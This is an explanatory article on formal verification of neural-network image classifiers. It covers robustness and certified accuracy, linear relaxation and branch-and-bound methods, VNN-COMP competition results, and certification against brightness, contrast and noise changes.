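# Formal verification of image classifiers, and why robust accuracy can fall as models grow

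## What robustness, certificates and robust accuracy mean

Formal verification of an image classifier means proving mathematically that it gives the correct label to every image in a precisely defined set. The set usually consists of one photograph and all its slightly altered versions, such as every version in which the brightness has shifted by up to 10%, or every version in which each pixel has changed by some tiny amount. Researchers took up the problem because neural networks that label ordinary photographs well can fail on altered copies that look the same to a person, and no test can check every copy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points to self-driving cars and the reading of medical scans as areas where such networks are already used and failure matters.

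### The classifier as a function

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

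The function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In most verification work that function is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The unit that computes one of these results, with its own weights and its own ReLU, is called a neuron. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), writes a layer as ReLU(Wz + b), where z is the output of the previous layer. The last layer omits the ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so the classifier is a fully known mathematical function, and we can try to prove things about it.

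### Adversarial examples

Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that a small, deliberate change to an input could get past the classifiers of the day. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks. They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. Changes averaging about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

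In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by ε × m × n, which can be large for an image with thousands of pixels. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. Their fast gradient sign method uses a single computation to find which direction for each pixel increases the network's error, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph, a shift of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary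 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network of the period.

### Local robustness

The perturbation set of an image is the set of all altered versions that the classifier must label the same way. Researchers most often study the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, in which each pixel value may change independently by at most ε. Even when the changes are hard to see, this set can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 2/255, each of the 3,072 values can stay the same or move up or down by one or two steps. This gives up to 5^3072 different image files, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Verifiers generally treat pixel values as continuous, so the set they check also includes images with values between these steps.

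The definition of robustness rests on the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The label is right while the margin is above zero. A network is locally robust at a test image x, with correct class y and perturbation set S, if

min over x′ in S of [ f(x′)_y − max over j ≠ y of f(x′)_j ] > 0.

Suppose the correct class "cat" scores 6.1 on the original image and the runner-up "dog" scores 4.0, a margin of 2.1. If the smallest margin anywhere in the set of altered images is 0.3, the network is robust at this image. If it is −0.2, the network mislabels at least one altered version. The verifier can therefore check robustness over infinitely many images by determining the sign of the smallest margin, which is how *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) states the task.

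People choose the set of images, and a proof about the classifier does not show that they chose well. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses values of ε small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the set (8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet). With a much larger ε, the set would contain images that a person would label differently, and it would be wrong to require the classifier to give them all the same label.

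Local robustness is a claim about one image and one set of changes to it. It does not cover another photograph of the same cat, a rotation of this one (if the set contains only pixel changes), or a slightly larger ε. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues object to fixing a single ε because two networks can look equally good at that value even if one fails just beyond it and the other withstands much larger changes. They prefer to estimate, for each image, the largest ε at which the label provably holds.

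Definitions also differ on whether the classifier's answer must be correct. Brau and colleagues call a classifier robust at an image if its answer is the same for every image in the perturbation set. They point out that such a certificate for a wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong. Under the margin condition above, a network cannot be robust at an image it misclassifies, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image.

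### Two other things called robustness

"Robustness" can also mean average performance on corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses the word this way. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast, to the ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, and averages the results. Local robustness is a worst-case measure, so one failure among a million altered versions of an image makes the network non-robust at that image, even though it hardly changes the average.

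A classifier can be much more accurate under random noise than under adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, and 51% still received the right label. Their adversarial changes were less than a tenth the size and brought accuracy to 0%. Random changes push the weighted sum up at some pixels and down at others, so they mostly cancel, whereas an adversarial change pushes it the same way at every pixel. Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial changes. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way, it still got 86.2% of their adversarial digits wrong.

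Accuracy on new kinds of images is a different measurement again. One experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained classifiers on dim photographs of traffic signs and tested them on bright ones. The result is ordinary accuracy on a second collection of photographs, and it doesn't establish how the classifiers behave on every image in a set around each photograph. All these measurements can involve brightness, so readers learn little from the phrase "robust to brightness" unless they know which measurement was used.

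### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image with its correct label, and a perturbation set. It returns a proof of robustness, a counterexample (an image in the set that the network mislabels), or no decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A proof covers infinitely many images and can't be checked this way, so it is important that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never calls a non-robust case robust. The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP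 2026)*).

A verifier is complete if it decides every case given enough time. Incomplete verifiers usually compute a lower bound on the smallest margin, using methods the next section explains. If the bound is above zero, the true minimum is too, which proves the network robust. If the true minimum is 0.3 but the bound is −0.5, the network is robust but the verifier cannot prove it.

Complete verification can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), the verifier Marabou always reached a decision on a network with a single layer of ten neurons. On larger networks, researchers set a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the case undecided, as an incomplete one can.

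Being robust and being provably robust are therefore separate properties. Brau and colleagues describe a network that is very hard to fool but that no practical method can prove robust. They also describe a simple linear classifier for which proofs are trivial, but whose margins are so small that the proofs cover almost nothing.

### Four accuracy figures

Researchers measure the robustness of a whole network by counting results over a test set. Suppose a network correctly labels 920 of 1,000 unaltered test images. A verifier proves robustness for 400 of those 920, researchers have found counterexamples for 350, and the remaining 170 are undecided.

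| Measure | Which images count | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | The network labels the unaltered image correctly | 920, or 92% |
| Attacked accuracy | The label is right and a search found no counterexample | 920 − 350 = 570, or 57% |
| Robust accuracy | The label is right for every image in the perturbation set | Between 400 and 570 |
| Certified accuracy | The label is right and a verifier proved robustness | 400, or 40% |

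Robust accuracy is the figure that everyone wants, and usually nobody knows it exactly. The others enclose it. A sound verifier proves only cases that really are robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. A robust image has no counterexample for an attack to find, so robust accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy. Hence

certified ≤ robust ≤ attacked,

and the gap between the two ends, 17 percentage points here, is exactly the share of undecided images. A better verifier raises the lower end and a better attack brings down the upper one. If a complete verifier had time to finish every image, the ends would meet.

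Attacks search for counterexamples and can miss some, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues therefore run AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four different attacks, on the networks they rank. They leave certified accuracy out of the ranking because it is often far below the true robust accuracy for networks that were not trained for certification.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for two networks with the same seven-layer architecture, tested on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The first used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered by an attack. Its standard accuracy was 88.23%, its attacked accuracy 73.26% and its certified accuracy 1.2%. The second used certified training, which directly improves the bounds that a verifier will compute, and scored 81.55%, 70.71%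 and 64.4% on the same three measures. The second network's robust accuracy is therefore between 64.4% and 70.71%, while the first's could be anywhere from 1.2% to 73.26%. This makes the first network's low certified accuracy very weak evidence that it is fragile.

The certified figures in this comparison come from only the first 500 test images, because proofs for adversarially trained networks take so long. Using a subset also explains why, in De Palma's results for another dataset, TinyImageNet, one network's certified accuracy (32.6%) is higher than its attacked accuracy (32.30%). Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed attacked accuracy only when both are measured on the same test images, with the same perturbation set and the same network.

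Papers use different names for these measures, and sometimes the same name for different ones. On the *RobustBench* leaderboard, "robust accuracy" means attacked accuracy, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses it for certified accuracy. The example network's "robust accuracy" would therefore be 57% on the leaderboard and 40% in the paper. Certified accuracy is also called "verified robust accuracy", as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), and "certified robust accuracy", as in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). Standard accuracy is often called "clean" or "natural" accuracy. Bosman and colleagues note that some papers also exclude images that the network misclassified before any perturbation. In the example, this would mean dividing by 920 instead of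 1,000, which would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 43% for the same network.

Maleki and Adibi stress that certified accuracy depends on both how robust the network is and how tight the verifier's bounds are. Suppose a larger network loses 150 of the 400 proofs. Certified accuracy drops to 25% whether those 150 images now have counterexamples or are merely undecided, but only counterexamples would show that the network does worse on them. If certified accuracy falls as networks grow, the larger networks could therefore be less robust or only harder to verify.

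## How a verifier proves that a classification cannot change

Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A bound above zero proves robustness. Interval bounds are fast to compute but often far below the true minimum. Linear relaxation takes longer but gives a closer bound. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller and smaller cases and applies a method of this kind to each until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take a very long time.

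### A network with two neurons

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how these methods work. Each input, x₁ and x₂, can be anything between −1 and 1, so the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the "image" (0, 0). The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

On the unaltered image both neurons output 0 and the margin is 2.5. The smallest margin in the set is 0.5, which occurs, for example, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. The network is therefore robust at this image. We can compare each method's answer with the true minimum of 0.5.

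Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two ReLUs, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on an input over the whole perturbation set. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) sorts neurons by these bounds. If l is above zero, the neuron is active and its output equals its input. If u is zero or less, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is linear over the whole set, so a verifier can treat it exactly. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, because it may be active for some images and inactive for others. Here z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

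### Interval bounds

With interval bounds, the verifier uses the lowest and highest possible values of a layer's inputs to bound each of its outputs. If the input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, then Wx + b lies within Wc + b ± |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval, so [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

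In the example, both intervals [−2, 2] become [0, 2]. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the classification cannot change.

The bound is too low because the two neurons cannot both reach 2. The output h₁ is 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, and h₂ is 2 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Interval bounds keep the range of each neuron but lose the fact that both depend on the same inputs. This loss can recur at every layer, which is one reason proofs get harder for larger networks.

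### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues introduced the version called CROWN in 2018, and Singh and colleagues introduced a closely related one, DeepPoly, in 2019. Both replace each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one above it and one below it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line runs through (l, 0) and (u, u). It is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU between l and u, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no bounding lines.

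With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both neurons enter the margin with a minus sign, so the verifier needs upper lines for both:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The input x₂ has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals. The lowest value of 0.5 − x₁ is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This is 1 higher than the interval bound, but it is still below zero, so it does not prove that the classification cannot change.

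When a neuron enters the margin with a plus sign, the verifier uses the lower line, and the choice of α can determine whether the proof succeeds. Take the quantity ReLU(z) − z/2, with z between −2 and 2. Its true minimum is 0. The lower line gives a bound of −1 with α = 0 or α = 1, but exactly 0 with α = 0.5. For each neuron, DeepPoly picks either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. A later method, α-CROWN, optimises all the α values by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any point and the result is still sound.

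In a deeper network the verifier works backwards. It starts from the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, replaces each ReLU by the appropriate line, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only pixels remain. The outcome is a linear function c·x + d that never exceeds the margin. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x̂, the minimum of that function is

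c·x̂ + d − ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|),

because the worst image moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the function. In the example c = (−1, 0), d = 0.5 and ε = 1, which gives −0.5 again.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to bound the input of every unstable neuron in every layer, usually by the same backward computation. Errors accumulate across layers because looser bounds put the upper line further from the ReLU. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). If the bounds on z₁ had been looser, at −4 and 4, this gap would have been 2 instead of 1.

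Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of pairs of lines. A zonotope describes each neuron as a midpoint plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same pixels share the same unknowns, so the pixels' effects can cancel, as x₂ did. In the two-neuron example, a zonotope also gives −0.5.

### Tighter relaxations

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the remaining error to two causes. The verifier may enclose the possible inputs of a layer's ReLUs in a larger, simpler shape (geometric loss), and it may fit a poor linear bound over that shape (functional loss). They show that all of α-CROWN's looseness at a layer is geometric loss from using a box of intervals as the shape, because its best linear bound has the same minimum over that box as the real function.

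In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce form a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The box that encloses it has twice the area and includes the corner (2, 2), which no input reaches. On the diamond, h₁ + h₂ is never more than 2. A verifier that used this joint constraint on the two neurons would prove a margin of at least 0.5 straight away. Several methods add such multi-neuron constraints, but finding useful ones in a network with many thousands of neurons takes time.

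Boxes lose more precision when the perturbation set is round. An ℓ2 ball limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, can describe round sets well, but Chiu and colleagues call it prohibitively slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. Methods built on straight lines scale to networks with millions of neurons.

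SDP-CROWN, from 2025, brought part of that precision into bound propagation by enclosing each layer's values in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. A layer's weights usually tilt the ellipsoid, and the aligned ellipsoid needed to enclose the tilted one can be much larger. This mattered little for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much they can magnify a change in the input, but it made the bounds loose on other networks. The 2026 method keeps the tilted shape and replaces the constraint that takes the most computation with a simpler condition that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without Lipschitz training, its better proofs raised certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes by 17% to 57.5% compared with the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound, without any change to the networks.

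### Branch and bound

If the bound is still below zero, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where an unstable neuron is on (z ≥ 0) and one where it is off (z ≤ 0). The neuron is linear in each case. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes branch and bound as repeating such splits until every case has an answer. The verifier computes a lower bound for one case at a time. If the bound is above zero, that case is settled. If not, the verifier checks whether the network really mislabels the image where the bound is lowest. If it does, the verifier has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the case again on another unstable neuron.

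In the example the relaxation is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it gives −0.5. The true margin there is 0.5 for every x₂, so there is no counterexample and the verifier splits. With both neurons split, there are four cases:

| Case | h₁ + h₂ | Largest value | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
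| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Every input falls into at least one of these cases, which proves that the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. The exact minimum is also 0.5.

A verifier would need only three cases, not four. After it splits the first neuron, the case z₁ ≤ 0 has h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and only the case z₁ ≥ 0 needs a second split. Settling cases early makes the method usable in larger networks, because k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 neurons.

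The order of splits affects how many cases remain. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the algorithm with DeepPoly as the bounding step and a separate rule for choosing the next neuron. The bounding step should also use the condition each split adds. In a case where z ≥ 0, the margin is at least margin − βz for any β ≥ 0, so the verifier can compute a lower bound on that expression over the whole perturbation set and adjust β to tighten it. β-CROWN includes the split conditions this way, without calling a slower solver. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs these computations for many cases at once on a GPU.

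SuperSimple, a tool that Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches. It returned 544 proofs in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. The gap would be smaller on ordinary test images, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the cases that plain CROWN could already prove.

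The same competition includes networks deliberately made harder to verify. A program called Relusplitter increases the number of unstable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes, so the network remains exactly as robust as before.

The verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. In the example, it could cut the range of x₁ at 0 and recompute the lines for each half. The lower bound on the margin is then 1.17 for the half with x₁ ≤ 0 and −0.17 for the other half. Cutting the second half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof with three pieces. This works well when there are few inputs, as in the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

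### The exact problem as a mixed-integer program

We can also write the whole problem as a set of equations and inequalities and give it to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Each unstable neuron gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the conditions force h = z and z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver minimises the margin subject to these conditions for every neuron. Because some variables must be whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer program. The example has two such variables, and the solver finds the true minimum of 0.5.

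If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions combine into h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. Solvers use this relaxed problem to get bounds, then branch on the variables that are not yet whole numbers.

In a paper first posted in 2017, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this approach to find the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so certified accuracy equaled accuracy under attack. They described this as the first such result for an MNIST classifier under ℓ∞ changes of that size.

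*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) finds that the full encoding is not competitive with α,β-CROWN on complex cases, even when the networks are small. The paper proposes a partial encoding, in which only selected neurons get a 0-or-1 variable and the others keep their linear relaxation. The α,β-CROWN team still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying the bounds l and u.

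### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so many well-known hard problems can be turned into questions about these networks. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three terms, such as "A or B or not C". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT problems into networks with one hidden layer.

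Simple neurons are enough for such a translation. Let inputs a, b and c stand for A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds. The first score is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every condition holds. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second score rules these out by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input for which the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

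Until recently, researchers could go further by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis (Fortnow 2026) with an algorithm that runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time (Aaronson 2026). Claims that verification must take exponential time are no longer supported if they rely on this hypothesis.

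The NP-completeness proof does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands. No one knows whether NP-complete problems have algorithms that are fast in every case, which is the P versus NP question. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and √log n is less than 4 even for a million variables. Existing complete verifiers still take exponential time in the worst case, because they may have to check a large share of the 2ᵏ combinations of unstable neurons.

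### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public record of what verifiers can do in practice. Each case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and related cases form a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams commit to their settings before the final test cases are public. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the other scores are scaled in proportion, so a benchmark with 1,000 cases has no more weight than one with 12. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the rest form an extended track.

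In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew, and the regular track had 16 benchmarks. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. These are the regular-track scores of the tools that competed in 2025, together with the runner-up of 2026:

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
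| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The verifier combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. In its first year it came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score.

Almost all the points α,β-CROWN missed in 2025 were on one benchmark, CIFAR-100, where NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 images. At least 19 of those proofs must be wrong, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 images. The organisers also published a second scoring that allowed for tiny rounding errors in counterexamples. Under that scoring, NNV scored 0 on CIFAR-100 and α,β-CROWN reached the full 1,600 points.

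The image classifier benchmarks cover a wide range of sizes. The table lists the number of proofs and counterexamples that α,β-CROWN returned each year.

| Networks | Parameters | Perturbation set | Cases | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | ℓ∞ ball, ε = 1/255 | 200 | 125 proofs, 0 counterexamples | 123 proofs, 0 counterexamples |
| Three binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | ℓ∞ balls of five radii | 45 | 0 proofs, 43 counterexamples | 0 proofs, 36 counterexamples |
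| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | ℓ∞ ball | 200 | 100 proofs, 29 counterexamples | 127 proofs, 33 counterexamples |
| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | ℓ∞ ball | 200 | 137 proofs, 38 counterexamples | 139 proofs, 38 counterexamples |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 17 proofs, 1 counterexample | 18 proofs, 0 counterexamples |

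VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 case and left more than a third of the transformer cases undecided. The perturbation sets explain part of the difference. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable, while every transformer case allows changes to all 3,072 input values. The type of network also matters, because transformers multiply computed values together and use functions other than ReLU, and a verifier has to relax each of these operations as well. The success on VGG-16, with its 138 million parameters, therefore depends on the particular perturbation sets. It does not mean that a verifier could certify VGG-16 on most ImageNet photographs at the radii used for small networks.

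The shares in the table are not certified accuracies either, because both benchmarks leave out some images. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, so its 125 proofs are 62.5% of the remaining cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excludes the easily verified images but keeps some cases with known counterexamples. The rise from 100 to 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 suggests real progress, though the images are drawn at random and luck may account for some of the rise.

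In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the next best tool had 123. No other tool found a counterexample that would contradict ACT's proofs. But the benchmark contains almost no cases with known counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues warned in 2025 that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs independently, the result is weak evidence that verifying transformers has suddenly become easy.

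Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, including 14.33% of the cases for the network with the most timeouts. The benchmark uses 60 of these cases and deliberately over-represents the slow ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33.

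### No single best verifier

The winner leads overall, but the tools perform very differently on particular problems. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how some of them work. VeriNet tracks each neuron as a symbolic expression in the inputs and works well when it can split a small number of inputs. The tool nnenum switches between fast, coarse descriptions of the possible values and slow, accurate ones, depending on how hard the current case is. Marabou 2.0 measures how far a candidate solution is from satisfying all the ReLU rules and tries to reduce that distance to zero. NeuralSAT uses a technique from 3-SAT solvers. When it finds that some combination of on and off neurons is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

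These designs suit different networks. In 2026, nnenum and α,β-CROWN both settled all 62 cases in a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. On a set of image classifiers, nnenum settled 22 of 180 cases and α,β-CROWN settled 152. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT settled as many cases as α,β-CROWN and was often faster.

Researchers have also compared verifiers on 79 networks outside the competition, measuring how many cases each tool solved, how long it took, and how much it added to a group of other tools. No tool was best on all the networks, and the strongest verifiers mostly complemented one another. Similarly, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, had competitive results on fully connected networks, but each solved many cases that the other could not. Running several verifiers on the same network can therefore raise its certified accuracy.

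## Certifying against brightness, contrast, noise and blur

The ℓ∞ ball allows any pattern of small pixel changes, including many that no camera would produce. Changes in lighting, haze and blur follow a more regular pattern across the image. When a cloud covers the sun, for example, all the pixels darken together, and one or two numbers describe the change. Perturbation sets with so few parameters are much easier to verify, and verifiers built for ℓ∞ balls can handle them after a small addition to the network.

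### From a change to a perturbation set

Noise changes every pixel value independently, so its perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball, with 3,072 free values for a 32 × 32 colour image.

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel value. A contrast change multiplies every value by the same number α (unrelated to the α of the linear relaxation). Together they turn an image x into

αx + b.

Scaling an image's contrast by α and shifting its brightness by b turns a pixel with the value 0.7 into 0.7α + b. For a fixed image, this is linear in α and b, so the altered images form a flat, two-dimensional patch in the 3,072-dimensional space of images. If only b varies, they form a line segment.

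Some researchers scale the pixels around a grey level μ instead of zero, so that higher contrast makes light areas lighter and dark areas darker. The altered image is then μ + α(x − μ), which equals αx + b with b = (1 − α)μ, so the change still has only one parameter, α.

Real images have a lowest and a highest pixel value. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and b is 0.2, the camera records 1, not 1.1. This clipping bends the line segment, but ReLUs can express it exactly, because for any number z

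min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Clipping adds work for the verifier only at pixels that may or may not be clipped. With a brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2, pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 are never clipped, so their extra ReLUs are stable. An MNIST image is mostly black background, so darkening it makes most of its pixels hit the limit. Leaving out clipping simplifies the problem, but the verifier then checks a different set of images, and its proof does not strictly apply to the clipped ones.

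### Why noise is the harder case

A proof for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 also covers every brightness shift of up to 0.1, because such a shift changes each pixel by at most 0.1 and clipping can only reduce the change. It also covers contrast changes that multiply each pixel x by a factor α between 0.9 and 1.1, since these change the pixel by at most 0.1x.

A network can be robust to every brightness shift but not to noise of 0.1. For example, suppose a two-pixel image has both pixels at 0.5, and the network's margin is 0.1 + x₁ − x₂. A brightness shift adds the same b to both pixels, so b cancels and the margin stays at 0.1. Noise can lower x₁ to 0.4 and raise x₂ to 0.6, which makes the margin −0.1, so the network misclassifies the image.

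In the full image space, brightness shifts form only one diagonal of a cube with 2³⁰⁷² corners. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, used this mismatch to argue against using pixel distance for such changes. In their example, brightening a digit moves it further from the original (17.16 on their scale) than covering it in random noise does (16.02). A ball large enough to contain the brightened digit therefore also contains noisy images that a person might not be able to label.

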